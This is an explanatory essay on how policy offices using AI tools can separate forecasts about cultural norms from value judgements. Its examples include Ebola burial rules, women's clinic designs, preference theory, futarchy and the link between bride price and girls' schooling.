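# Handling cultural and value pluralism in AI-assisted policy decisions

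## What culture and AI each do in a policy decision

Governments increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to prepare policy decisions by forecasting a measure's effects, summarising public submissions and drafting text. The public rarely shares a single set of values, and people's customs affect how they respond to a measure. Someone therefore has to decide whether to treat those customs only as evidence about what will happen, or also as standards for what ought to happen. AI makes these two roles easier to confuse because a single fluent answer can mix forecasts with value judgements.

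### A burial rule in eastern Congo

An Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in mid-May 2026 shows the difference. The bodies of people who die of Ebola still carry a great deal of virus, so only health workers handle them, and families may not perform the customary rites. By early September the disease had killed nearly 3,200 people among more than 6,600 confirmed cases, according to *DR Congo's Ebola Burial Teams Battle Community Anger, Fatigue and Fear* (Bagalwa and Adetayo, 2026). Bereaved families had been attacking burial teams since May. One burial worker said that a family would normally receive the body and treat it as it wished, following "our African customs". The policy question is how far, if at all, the government should let families take part.

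The custom is a fact about how people will respond to a ban, and a forecaster who left it out would expect too much of a strict one. In June, *Faith, Fear and Trust*, from UN News, described a village where people threatened the health workers who had come to help with a burial and forced them to leave. The family then buried the body itself, which may have exposed dozens more people. During the West African epidemic of 2014–2016, some families concealed deaths so that nobody would cremate or bury their relatives without consent, according to *The impact of traditional and religious practices on the spread of Ebola*. In Sierra Leone, investigators saw workers load unmarked body bags into a truck and learned that relatives could not watch the burials. *Improving Burial Practices and Cemetery Management During an Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* concludes that such treatment might have helped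 the virus spread by discouraging people from reporting deaths. This conclusion rests on a small number of direct observations, but the authorities did rewrite the procedure so that families could keep many of their rites.

For some families, the custom can also decide what the policy should be, because they believe the dead belong with their relatives whatever the infection figures. (Not all resistance is a moral claim. UN News found that some families blame the deaths on witchcraft or poisoning.) Paul Olale of the Kenya Red Cross disagrees that custom should decide the policy. He told The Standard, in *Why safe burial protocols matter in containing virus*, that his teams know the customs and make room for rites that carry no risk, but "we do not allow them to override safety protocols". Better forecasting cannot settle this disagreement. Even proof that bans drive burials into hiding, and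 that Olale's rule therefore leads to more deaths than he expects, would not establish that families have a right to the body.

### Norms, values and pluralism

A cultural norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should behave, which members learn from one another and often enforce. An outsider can establish that a norm exists, and how strictly members enforce it, without judging whether it is good. A value is something a person considers worthwhile, fair or right, and it gives that person grounds for judging one outcome better than another.

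*Culture, Values and Public Policy* (Muers, 2018) mostly treats norms and values together, because how a group behaves depends so much on what its members consider an admirable life. This does little harm when explaining why a policy failed, but it is riskier when deciding what a policy is for. People follow some norms only because they fear the reaction if they stop, and they hold some values that no norm around them supports.

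Value pluralism is the view that there are several genuine values which can conflict and cannot all be reduced to one. Its best-known statement is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, and he returned to it thirty years later in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. Berlin argued that liberty and equality, or justice and mercy, can each be a real good and still conflict. He was rejecting monism, the old belief that all true answers about how to live must fit together, so that a wise enough government could satisfy every real value at once. For Berlin, whoever chooses between conflicting values gives up something of worth, even when the choice is right. On this view, the Congolese rule may be fully justified and still take something real from Sofia Wanito, whom Bagalwa and Adetayo interviewed after her daughter's death. Wanito saw the body only through a hospital window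 and could not touch the coffin.

Pluralists usually add that some values are incommensurable, meaning that they share no common unit of measurement, so no fixed amount of one makes up for a given loss of another. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), described a test for a strong form of this. Suppose an official compares closed burial with supervised family burial and finds neither better. If the two were exactly equal, any small improvement to closed burial, such as a team that arrives an hour sooner, should make it the better option. If the official still cannot rank the improved closed burial above family burial, the two were not equal, and "better", "worse" and "equal" do not cover the case. Sceptics answer that the official may simply be unsure of a ranking that does exist, and the test alone cannot rule that out. Either way, officials can still make a reasoned choice when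 values are incommensurable, but they cannot do it by converting everything into a single unit and adding up.

Pluralism is different from disagreement. Two epidemiologists who care only about infections may disagree about burials because they read the data differently, and at least one of them is wrong. A single mourner may want both the rite and her family's safety without disagreeing with anyone. Pluralism is also different from cultural relativism, the view that a group's own norms settle what is right for that group. Berlin compared relativism to one person preferring coffee and another champagne, with nothing more to say about it. He thought people could understand the values of other cultures from the inside and also criticise them.

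Relativism depends on a group having one settled set of norms, which real cultures seldom have. In August 2014, heavy rain in Monrovia, the Liberian capital, brought recently buried bodies to the surface, and the president made cremation compulsory, though it was taboo. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* reports that people accepted cremation "reluctantly and incompletely". Burial teams collected an estimated total of fewer than half of all bodies. A briefing could easily omit the partial acceptance and say only that Liberians reject cremation.

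*Social Consequences of Ebola Containment Measures in Liberia* draws on participants' accounts and fieldwork around Monrovia. Participants agreed that the number of bodies in August and September had made cremation necessary, but they objected to how officials carried it out and to its continuing after deaths had fallen. All respondents said that unsafe funerals had become much rarer, including representatives of the Poro and Sande secret societies, which had a reputation for resisting change. The media portrayed Muslims as unwilling to adapt, but the leader of one of Monrovia's largest Muslim communities urged safe handling of the dead in a newspaper article. People may overstate their own compliance. Even so, burial norms that looked fixed in August had loosened by October, and Liberians had argued about them among themselves throughout.

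### What governments use AI for

In most current examples, the AI is a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can answer questions, summarise and draft. *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI* (Medaglia, 2025) reviews its uses across the life of a policy. The four that matter most here are forecasting a measure's effects, analysing what people say in consultations, helping officials compare options, and drafting.

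AI use in drafting and legislative work is the easiest to track, because parliaments answer surveys about it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, a worldwide association of national parliaments, reported in *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026) that 88% of parliaments now use AI in some way, according to preliminary figures, and that much of this use is informal and undeclared. The *45th Bi-annual Report* (early 2026) of COSAC, the conference of European affairs committees from parliaments across the European Union, gives more detail. Of thirty parliamentary chambers that described their tools, eighteen used them to draft or summarise documents, sixteen for research and only five to analyse legislative proposals. None used them to manage letters from citizens.

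Italy appears in several of those categories. Its Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, find overlaps and flag possible filibustering, as Stokel-Walker (2026) describes in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* The lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, backs a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards. The Chamber is also piloting tools that help write texts and amendments, according to Taglialatela in *Le assemblee rappresentative nell’era dell’intelligenza artificiale*.

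Brazil's Chamber of Deputies launched its Ulysses system in 2018 and made it an institution-wide AI programme in December 2025, as Apolitical reports in *How the Chamber of Deputies uses AI across high-volume legislative tasks*. The part staff see most is an assistant that answers their questions using bills, speeches, voting records and the Chamber's rules. By August 2026 it was also starting to automate some internal processes, according to the OECD's *Ulysses chat* (2026).

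Apolitical's *Testing whether AI can draft plain-language summaries of new laws* describes a narrower trial in New Zealand in 2025. The Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether an LLM could write a usable first draft of an explanatory note, the plain summary of what each clause of a bill is meant to achieve. The Office limited the trial to bills that amend an existing law. Ordinary software parsed the documents and the model wrote only the summaries, which were better when it worked on small sections. Larger models generally drafted better, but their mistakes were harder to catch. The Office stopped at a prototype and measured no time savings.

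A clerical error in Estonia's Gambling Tax Act prompted a push to check bills with AI. The error, which came to light in January 2026, had exempted online casinos from tax for the year, at a cost that Stokel-Walker puts at about €2 million a month. Luukas Ilves, a former government technology official, gave the Act to two commercial models, and both immediately found inconsistencies. He then built a prototype that checks pending bills for broken cross-references, faulty arithmetic and contradictions between a bill and its explanatory memorandum. Prime Minister Kristen Michal urged parliament to adopt a similar tool, as ERR News reported in *Estonian prime minister recommends parliament use AI to check bills*.

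Other governments have gone further into substance. Kazakhstan's parliament used its own platform to help write a bill on children's safety online, with more than 120 amendments, and plans to use it to model the consequences of proposed laws, the state news agency reported in Qazinform's *Kazakhstan drafts its first bill using AI-Quryltai platform*. In Virginia, the governor ordered every state agency to use a company's AI tool to help cut regulation by a third, according to McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*

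### Where a value judgement can enter unnoticed

AI drafting can partly settle questions of value before officials review the text, though officials tend to describe it as technical support. In Qazinform's *Qurultay drafts Kazakhstan's first AI-generated bill*, a Kazakh deputy says that "AI does not determine the content of public policy," while the deputy speaker credits the platform with helping to develop the bill's measures. One measure is a filter that would keep children away from any unverified app. The draft that reached the deputies therefore already contained a partial answer to how much freedom to give up for how much safety. The deputies reviewed and refined every proposal, but people who start from a finished text are likely to correct it more readily than they reconsider its aims.

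Even forecasting, which looks like the safest of the four jobs, requires someone to choose what to forecast. A model that predicts Ebola infections over the next month gives no weight to whether relatives will trust a clinic next year, or to how they grieve. The choice of outcome excludes these concerns, even if nobody decided that they don't matter.

Sorting consultation responses requires judgement. Software that groups them into themes, as the British government's tool does, has to treat "let us bring the body home" and "let us watch the burial" as one demand or as two. Medaglia warns that such tools may give extra weight to people at ease online. The Italian Senate's amendment tool raises a related problem, because a hundred near-identical amendments may be pure obstruction or the only leverage a minority has. An official cannot tell which from textual similarity alone.

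Comparing policy options requires weighing their different benefits. Suppose, with invented figures, that closed burial prevents 50 infections and allows no family rites, while supervised burial prevents 46 and allows 200. Score each option as infections prevented plus *w* times the number of rites. Closed burial scores 50 and supervised burial scores 46 + 200*w*, so supervised burial wins when *w* is above 0.02, that is, when fifty rites count for more than one infection. Any recommendation based on this score implies some value of *w*, and a table that lists only infections sets it to zero. Muers makes the same point with school league tables. Data can show which subjects lead to higher earnings, but someone who doubts that earnings are what matters will still not accept a ranking based on them. If preventing infections and allowing rites are incommensurable, there is no correct *w* for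 the software to find, and an official has to make the choice openly and answer for it.

The wording of an explanatory note, which gives the purpose of a clause, can affect how readers judge that clause. A note on a burial rule could describe its purpose as "preventing unsafe funerals" or as "limiting family rites during an epidemic", and both would be accurate. Even Ilves's error-checker, which has the least room for judgement of any tool here, can only report that a bill and its memorandum contradict each other, so somebody still has to decide which of them expresses what parliament wanted.

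Factual mistakes tend to come to light because people can check them against a source. TechCentral.ie's *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* reports that Parliament staff have found AI-written amendments citing laws that do not exist, and that the Parliament's legal experts once spent two days showing that an AI tool had given a member wrong advice. There is no similar way to check how much weight a value was given if nobody wrote it down.

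### Two dangers and an order of work

When value judgements enter this way, it is easy to treat whatever a culture approves of, or whatever most people approve of, as right. Deferring to a culture in practice hands the decision to whoever gets to say what the culture approves of, and in Liberia the common account of who would resist was wrong about both the secret societies and the Muslims. Public acceptance does matter, and Muers argues that in a democracy it has value even when it does not improve results. But Muers also observes that democracies have sometimes kept the peace by putting one dominant set of values first, and cites the argument that heated debates over gay rights and the position of women began only when people challenged a consensus that had given them no voice. The two mistakes overlap because "the culture" in a briefing is often just the majority within the group.

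An office can protect against both largely by doing its work in the right order. It first separates its predictions from the criteria it will use to judge the predicted outcomes. Next it works out how local norms will change what each option achieves, and checks any AI estimate of those norms and effects against evidence from real people. It then asks which norms may count as reasons for or against an option, because a norm that predicts behaviour well may still be a poor guide to what is right. If an AI system is advising on that question, the office has to find out which values the system's answers tend to favour. Finally, the office gathers the views of the people affected, chooses a rule for combining conflicting views, and fits the result to the law and to the institutions that must carry it out.

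## Separating predictions from decision criteria

Decision theorists value an option with uncertain results by multiplying the probability of each outcome by how good that outcome would be, and then adding up the products. With the local culture written in, the formula is:

V(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*, *c*) × *v*(*o*)

Here *a* is the option, *c* is the culture, and *o* is one possible outcome. P(*o* | *a*, *c*) is the probability of *o* if the office adopts *a* in culture *c*, *v*(*o*) is the value of *o*, and Σ sums over all outcomes.

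Suppose, with invented figures, that a ban on family burials prevents 50 infections if families obey it and 20 if they hide their dead. In a district where the chance of obedience is 90%, the ban prevents 47 infections on average (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20). In a district with a stronger burial custom, where the chance is 50%, it prevents 35. An infection is equally bad in both districts, so *v* is the same and the difference comes entirely from the chance of obedience.

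### Where a norm can enter the formula

A norm works as a predictor when it changes the probabilities of a policy's outcomes. *Minding morality* (2021), a paper on simulated societies, argues that models that omit a population's moral norms give wrong estimates of how well a policy will work. Norms affect the results of ordinary programmes too. In Indonesia, new schools increased girls' schooling more among groups where the groom's family pays a bride price than among other groups.

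A norm can also be a component of welfare, and it then enters *v* because following it, or having to break it, makes someone's own life go better or worse. Sofia Wanito's loss when she could not touch her daughter's coffin is an example. That loss counts even if it has no effect on infections, and its size depends on how much the rite mattered to her. A survey of how many neighbours disapprove of closed burial would reveal very little about the size of her loss.

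A norm becomes a decision criterion when it is part of the standard for judging policies. "The dead belong with their relatives" could be a weight that adds value to every outcome in which families bury their own dead, or a constraint that rules out closed burial before anyone compares outcomes. Unlike a constraint, a weight can be overridden if enough infections are at stake. Cultural relativists hold that a group's own norms belong among the decision criteria by right, but that claim needs its own argument.

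One norm can do all of this at once, as the burial custom does, provided the analyst gives a separate reason for each place it appears.

### Three designs for a women's clinic

A health office is choosing between three clinic designs. X is an ordinary open clinic, Y has female staff and makes home visits, and Z treats a married woman only if her husband consents. For simplicity, the office cares about one outcome, the share of women who get care, so the formula reduces to expected reach. The figures are invented. The last three columns add approval, with a weight *w*, to reach.

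| Design | Women reached (%) | Residents who approve (%) | Score, *w* = 0 | Score, *w* = 0.2 | Score, *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, open clinic | 20 | 30 | 20 | 26 | 35 |
| Y, female staff and home visits | 50 | 40 | 50 | 58 | 70 |
| Z, husband's consent | 40 | 70 | 40 | 54 | 75 |

Y ranks first if only reach counts. If approval also counts, Z ranks above Y when 40 + 70*w* is greater than 50 + 40*w*, or when *w* exceeds 1/3. X never ranks first because it trails Y on both measures.

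Suppose the district has 3,000 women who need care and 9,000 adult residents. Moving from Y to Z means that 300 fewer women get care and 2,700 more residents approve. At the tipping point, the modest-sounding weight of 1/3 therefore treats nine approvals as worth one woman's care. Someone might be willing to defend that rate, but an official who reads in an AI-drafted briefing that Z "performs best overall" would not know that the ranking depends on such a trade-off.

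### Counting one objection twice

Some of the people who disapprove of Y will keep women away from it by refusing permission, gossiping or withholding the bus fare. The forecast that Y will reach 50% of women already includes this effect. Suppose that everyone who does not approve of Y disapproves, which makes disapproval 60%, and that every ten points of disapproval lower a clinic's reach by 2.5 points. Disapproval then lowers Y's reach by 15 points, so Y would reach 65% of women if nobody objected.

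Approval and disapproval add up to 100, so adding *w* times approval ranks the designs exactly as subtracting *w* times disapproval does. Write *R* for the reach a design would have without objections and *D* for disapproval. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every design, the score is:

*R* − 0.25*D* − *wD* = *R* − (0.25 + *w*)*D*

Each point of disapproval reduces reach by a quarter of a point. With *w* at 1/3, the score falls by 0.58 per point of disapproval, more than twice the true effect. If the office included approval because unpopular clinics attract fewer patients, it has counted that effect twice, and *w* should be zero.

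A further deduction for disapproval makes sense only if disapproval causes harm that the clinic's reach doesn't capture, such as family quarrels or distress among residents. The office should then estimate those harms and value them as outcomes. The approval figure is a poor substitute for these estimates because a resident can disapprove of the clinic without feeling distressed or quarrelling with anyone.

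### Taking the approval figure away

Analysts can test whether approval is acting as a decision criterion by removing the approval figure while keeping the predicted outcomes fixed, including any effect of disapproval on them. If the recommendation changes, approval was a decision criterion, and someone has to defend it as one or drop it. In the clinic example, with *w* at 0.5, Z beats Y by 75 to 70, but without the approval column Y wins by 50 to 40.

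If an AI model wrote the recommendation, the tester has to give the model the reach figures and tell it not to revise them. Otherwise the model may change its forecast when the tester removes the approval figure, and the comparison will no longer isolate the effect of removing that figure. The tester should also run each version several times, because the same prompt can produce different answers.

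An unchanged recommendation is weaker evidence than a changed one. At a weight of 0.2, Y wins with or without the approval figure, but approval could still decide a closer case. Exaggerating the figures helps expose small weights. If the tester sets approval at 0% for Y and 100% for Z, Z wins whenever *w* exceeds 0.1.

Some evidence suggests that language models can separate an assessment from the priorities applied to it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) examined models that advise on how urgently emergency patients need care. Capable models all ranked the patients well. A deployed tool was unsafe by default in large part because of the rule that turned its assessments into actions, since nobody had specified how bad each kind of error was. The priorities implicit in the models' advice also differed between models and between reasoning settings. When prompts stated the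 priorities in ordinary language, capable models followed them consistently. Emergency triage is very different from clinic policy, but any office could easily try stating its priorities in the prompt.

The test cannot detect a value that has already shaped the forecast. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) found that models' answers shift from what is statistically likely towards an ideal. *OptimismBench* (2026), which measures whether models favour good outcomes over bad ones when they judge probabilities, found errors in both directions. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model was optimistic, while its larger Opus and Sonnet models were pessimistic. Political leanings could distort forecasts in a similar way, and *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes that earlier evaluations mostly measured models' accuracy rather than whether their errors leaned one way.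 If a model's forecast for Y is too high because home visits sound admirable, removing the approval column will not reveal the error, but comparing the forecast with attendance records from real clinics might.

### Measures that already contain a value

The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. "Seventy per cent of residents approve of Z" does not imply "the office should choose Z" without a further premise, such as that the office should do whatever most residents approve of. One can test whether a recommendation depends on such a premise by removing the approval figure and checking whether the remaining reasons still support it.

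One objection to this separation is that much of what governments measure already depends partly on value judgments. Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, gives the example of British inflation figures. Measuring changes in the cost of living means comparing how well households can afford to live, so statisticians have to decide what living well involves. The headline index follows a basket of 700 goods and weights households by their share of total spending, which gives richer households more influence. Anti-poverty campaigners objected that the basket held too few of the cheap own-brand products on which the poorest depend. They accepted the recorded prices but wanted the index to reflect poorer households' costs.

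"Reach" has the same weakness. It counts a wife who attends Z with her husband's permission the same as one who attends Y without asking anyone, so choosing it as a column is already a value judgement, made before anyone chooses a weight. A resident who cares most about women deciding for themselves would want to know how many wives can get care without permission, and under Z none can, by design.

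Predictions can still be separated from decision criteria, but only after the office has defined reach. People with opposed values can then check the same forecast against the same attendance records. The definition is part of the criteria, and the office has to defend it as a criterion.

Choosing the definition democratically solves only part of the problem. Thoma imagines a family that chooses its holiday destination from a dossier almost entirely about ice cream, because most of the children care about nothing else. The child who loves swimming can accept losing the vote, but can't tell which destinations have a beach, and so can't argue for one or suggest a compromise. Thoma calls this epistemic inequality. People who lost the argument over what to measure have no figures to use in the next argument or to hold the government to account.

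Thoma proposes publishing more measures and combining fewer of them. New Zealand's dashboard reports twelve dimensions of wellbeing without adding them up, and the OECD's Better Life Index lets users set their own weights. Someone still has to choose the dimensions, and a minister who must pick one clinic still has to weigh them, but voters can see the minister do it. In the clinic case, adding a column for care without permission would help a lot.

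### Wishes about how other people live

Economists often define welfare as the satisfaction of people's preferences, and on that definition the 70% approval of Z looks like welfare. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that this definition conflated two kinds of preference. A personal preference concerns a person's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, while an external preference concerns what other people get. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) repeats Dworkin's example of a law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant may support the policy because it improves his own chances, or because he has contempt for black people. Similarly, a woman who would feel safer if her husband had agreed to her treatment has a personal preference for Z, while a man who thinks other men's wives should have to ask their husbands has an external one.

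Dworkin argued that a calculation of welfare should ignore external preferences. If it counts them, a person's prospects depend partly on how much other people respect her, which undermines the equal treatment that made the calculation attractive. He called this double counting. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that leaving such preferences out undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks the charge of double counting is circular, and Dworkin later said he had meant the phrase only as a summary of his argument. The arithmetical error in the clinic score is an error whether or not external preferences should count.

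Dworkin's stronger argument is that a theory that gives everyone's preferences equal weight cannot be neutral about an external preference that it stop doing so, such as a Nazi's wish that Jews' preferences count for less. Chang sees no strict contradiction, because a utilitarian can think a view false and still count the satisfaction of those who hold it. But that utilitarian would then harm some people to carry out other people's opinions, which she herself rejects. Chang also finds a ban on political and moral preferences both too broad and too narrow. It would exclude egalitarian convictions along with racist ones, but still allow preferences that come from the ordinary habit of sympathising most with people like oneself.

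The philosopher R. M. Hare defended counting every preference, arguing that in real life the suffering of victims will outweigh the satisfaction of bigots. Chang replies that, however mild each bigot's satisfaction, the total will exceed the victims' suffering if there are enough bigots per victim. Giving external preferences less weight only raises the ratio required, so Chang would exclude them completely. Similarly, in the clinic example, if each onlooker's approval has any fixed value, enough onlookers will outweigh any given number of patients.

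Hart's worry about undercounting can be answered without adding opinions to the sum. Residents who believe that wives should ask permission can try to change the criteria by arguing for that belief and voting on it. Chang cites the political theorist Brian Barry's remark that it would be eccentric to treat someone's judgement about social welfare as an ingredient of social welfare. A survey can ask residents which clinic they would want for themselves and, separately, which rules other people should have to follow, since only the first answer is evidence about their own welfare.

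The line between personal and external preferences is not always clear. Dworkin never defined a "good", and Chang points out that a broad enough definition makes any external preference personal, including a husband's wish that his own wife should ask him. A distinction of Amartya Sen's, which Chang also discusses, helps here. A mother who worries whenever her daughter travels alone suffers herself, while a man who objects on principle may not suffer at all. People plainly do give up their own good knowingly for a principle, which would be impossible if getting what they wanted always made their own lives better.

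The American custody dispute *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984) is a harder case for this separation. A Florida court took a child away from a white mother who had married a black man, partly because it expected other people's prejudice to hurt the child. The Supreme Court overturned the decision. It said that private biases might be beyond the law's reach, but that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". The Florida court had used prejudice only as a predictor, and its prediction may well have been right. Treating a norm as a prediction rather than a decision criterion therefore does not make every use of it acceptable. A forecast that wives will need permission is a reason to plan home visits, but it may be a bad reason to make the rules require permission.

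### Approval from people with few options

Even after the office sets external preferences aside, the women's own answers can mislead. Social theorists call a preference adaptive when a person has fitted it to the options available. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Some of the women who approve of Z may never have known a clinic that would see them alone. If the office treats their approval as proof that Z serves them well, it may be justifying a new restriction with preferences shaped by an old one.

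But officials could label any inconvenient answer adaptive and stop listening to women altogether. Uma Narayan raised a version of this objection in *Minds of Their Own* (2002), arguing that women who comply with restrictive customs often know exactly what they are doing and are bargaining for what they can get. A woman may approve of Z because it is the only design her husband would tolerate. Her answer is then a forecast about her own household, probably a better one than the office could make, so it belongs in the reach figure.

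Better questions can separate these cases to some extent. The office can ask women which clinic they would choose if their husbands accepted all three, and compare their answers with those of women who have used a clinic like Y elsewhere. Preferences that women still hold after such experience are harder to dismiss. Even a well-founded suspicion only weakens approval as evidence of wellbeing, and it doesn't give officials the authority to overrule a woman about her own treatment. The designs also differ on this point, because Y lets a woman decide whether to ask for her husband's agreement first, while Z requires her to ask.

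### "Infeasible because unpopular"

An adviser who gives approval no weight can still let it decide the matter by reporting that Y is infeasible. This is presented as a prediction but gives no probability. Suppose objectors have a probability *q* of forcing Y to close before it treats anyone, and Z faces no such risk. Y's expected reach is then 50(1 − *q*), which exceeds Z's 40 as long as *q* is below 20%. If the office could fall back on X after a closure, Y's expected reach is 50 − 30*q*, which exceeds Z's as long as *q* is below one third. An adviser who rules out Y on grounds of reach is therefore claiming that *q* is above the relevant threshold, and should be able to say who would close Y and how.

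An adviser can sometimes justify a high *q*. An official who had predicted Liberians' reluctance over compulsory cremation would have been worth listening to. But the common expectation that the country's secret societies would resist proved wrong, so a group's reputation alone is weak evidence for a high *q*.

If officials cannot publish an estimate of how far they expect a local leader to go, they can still write the number down for whoever makes the decision. *q* also depends on what officials do. If objectors learn that a threat of closure is enough to remove Y, they have a reason to threaten. If the office spends some of the budget on talking to husbands first, *q* may fall, and "Y with mediation" becomes a fourth option to compare with Z.

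### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government built on this separation. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and officials would calculate it after the fact. Speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. If market prices clearly indicated that a proposal would increase expected welfare, the proposal would become law. Hanson argues that democracies often adopt policies that informed people already know to be harmful, and that betting markets are good at drawing out this knowledge because people can profit by correcting wrong prices. He cites markets that predicted American elections better than opinion polls did, and printer sales better than Hewlett-Packard's own forecasts.

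For the clinic, one contract might pay a dollar multiplied by the share of women reached, with all bets refunded unless the district adopts Y. A similar contract would cover Z. Prices of 50 and 40 cents would represent forecasts that Y would reach 50% of women and Z would reach 40%. Traders would consider residents' disapproval only as far as it affected attendance. A council that wanted approval to count for its own sake would have to add it to the welfare measure publicly and give it a weight, which makes this a very effective way to bring criteria into the open. The council could also include principles, because *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, an early version of Hanson's main paper, allows the measure to count some actions as good or bad in themselves.

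The forecasting half has a weakness, which the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight (2025) describes in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw*. These bets estimate what will happen if one observes a choice, but the office needs to know what that choice would cause. For example, districts that choose Y may be the ones whose councils already take women's health seriously, so traders would pay more for the Y contract even if home visits achieved nothing.

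Letting the market make the decision does not solve this, as Dynomight shows with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B lands either always heads or always tails, and a trader puts the chance of "always heads" at 59%. The market will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund bets on the other. The trader should pay more for B, even though B is less likely to land heads. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get the money back.

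Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices in such cases are badly biased, and describes a real market on the two coins in which everyone bid B well above A. He argues that the bias arises only when traders set a price, new information arrives, and then someone decides. An office can avoid it by announcing the moment of decision just beforehand and letting people with inside knowledge trade, or by making some decisions at random. This is a good reply in principle, but in practice officials learn things late and rarely decide on schedule. Choosing clinics at random in some districts would also be a trial, which measures the effect directly, although a market could give its estimate sooner.

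Allowing insiders to trade has its own risks. The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything* describes apparent insiders making large profits by betting on American military action in Venezuela and Iran in early 2026, and quotes a senator who thought people deciding on the war had probably bet on it. Bettors also threatened an Israeli journalist to make him change a report that their winnings depended on. Under futarchy, whoever counts the women at the clinic could face the same pressure.

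The welfare measure is also the kind of single number that Thoma warns about. People who think that some values are incommensurable will doubt that a correct version exists. A few people may also end up defining it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) considers futarchy in online organisations whose members govern by vote, and warns that a handful of parties might fix the values embedded in a given market even if the members routinely approve it. Hanson himself has blurred the line between predictions and values by proposing that speculators help choose the values. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* suggests giving perhaps 30% of the weight to a "sacred" goal, such as a million people living in space, and using test markets to indicate which goal and weight would best serve Hanson's own aim of preventing civilisation from collapsing.

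Hanson first posted the idea in 1996, and *My Best Idea* (2026) reports that real trials have begun only in the last few years. Without waiting for them or letting a market decide anything, an office can collect forecasts of several outcomes from markets, models or experts, and leave elected people to weigh them in public. But it should not expect the public to separate forecasting from weighing just because the procedure does. In *We Need Elites To Value Adaption*, Hanson concedes that people denounce market estimates that seem to conflict with deeply shared morals, and that a government which needs public support will therefore seldom carry out policies that elites consider immoral. His evidence is thin, consisting largely of one scandal over an earlier market of his and the agreement of five language models. But his point fits the clinic example, since a resident who believes that a wife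 should ask her husband is making a moral claim, and is unlikely to be satisfied when the office treats it only as a reason for low attendance.

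## How local norms change what a policy achieves

Including local culture in a forecast is worth the work only if culture changes a policy's results enough to matter. The most convincing evidence on this comes from cases where one government ran the same programme among groups with different customs. If the results differ, the programme's design cannot fully explain the difference.

### New schools and bride price

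In the 1970s Indonesia built nearly 62,000 primary schools, about two for every thousand children then enrolled. Early studies found that this increased schooling for boys but not, on average, for girls. *Bride Price and Female Education* (Ashraf, Bau and colleagues, 2020) looked separately at girls whose ethnic group traditionally has a bride price, a payment from the groom or his family to the bride's parents. These payments average 80% of a year's GDP per head, although half of couples report less than 9%.

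The researchers compared women young enough to have used the new schools with women too old for them, in districts that received many schools and in districts that received few. In groups that practise bride price, each extra school per 1,000 children raised the share of girls who finished primary school by 2.5 percentage points. In other groups the effect was close to zero. The same comparison between two sets of women who were both too old to benefit showed no effect, as expected.

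Zambia, which built more than 5,600 schools between 1994 and 2007, shows a similar pattern. One extra school per square kilometre was associated with a 4.2-point rise in girls' enrolment in groups that practise bride price, and no detectable rise in other groups. Adding that many schools would be an enormous building programme. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation corresponds to a rise of about 1.1 points in bride-price groups.

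The evidence that schools helped only bride-price groups is weaker than the evidence that schools helped those groups more than others. In the basic Indonesian comparison, the gap between the groups is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it becomes significant only when the researchers control for religion. In Zambia, the estimated effect is positive for both groups after controlling for other customs, such as tracing descent through the mother, though it is still larger for girls from bride-price groups. Fujisaki (2026), in *Policy for Closing Education Gaps across Gender and Culture*, notes that studies using newer Indonesian data do find a benefit for girls on average.

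### Why the custom changes parents' decisions

Ashraf and colleagues explain the difference through the marriage market. In their model, educated men gain more than uneducated men do from marrying educated women, who are scarce. Men compete for educated women, so the woman's side can claim all the extra value that her education brings to the marriage. The woman receives this gain herself unless bride price is customary, in which case her parents receive it as a higher payment.

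Parents in the model care about their daughter's benefits, but less than about their own. Let *k* be the cost of schooling, *s* what the girl gets out of school itself, *R* her later extra earnings and *M* the marriage gain, with *R* and *M* discounted to the present. Let *g*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that parents give to her benefits. Parents without bride price send her to school if:

*g*(*s* + *R* + *M*) ≥ *k*

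Parents who will receive a bride price send her if:

*g*(*s* + *R*) + *M* ≥ *k*

If *M* is 10 and *g* is one half, the marriage gain counts for 5 in the first family's decision and 10 in the second's. We would therefore expect girls in bride-price groups to get more schooling than other girls even before anyone builds a new school, and in Indonesia their enrolment is 4 to 5 percentage points higher.

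The larger response to new schools in bride-price groups depends on how many girls are close to being sent. A nearby school lowers *k* for every family, but it changes the decision only for those who were just short of sending their daughter. Suppose most girls would benefit modestly from school and a few would benefit a great deal. When girls' education is rare, parents without bride price send only the few, while parents with bride price require a smaller benefit, closer to what most girls would get. Reducing the required benefit equally in both groups then brings in more girls from the bride-price group. Where nearly all girls already attend, bride-price groups can respond less by the same reasoning, so a forecaster should not apply the Indonesian result to a country with high enrolment.

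Several findings fit this account. In Indonesia, parents receive a bride price about 58% higher for a daughter who finished primary school than for one who did not. In a suburb of Lusaka, Zambia's capital, 69% of respondents named education among the three main things that set the price. Boys, whose parents receive no such payment, do not show the same pattern. The researchers checked whether bride-price families were richer, had fewer children or treated daughters better, and found no evidence that any of this explained the difference.

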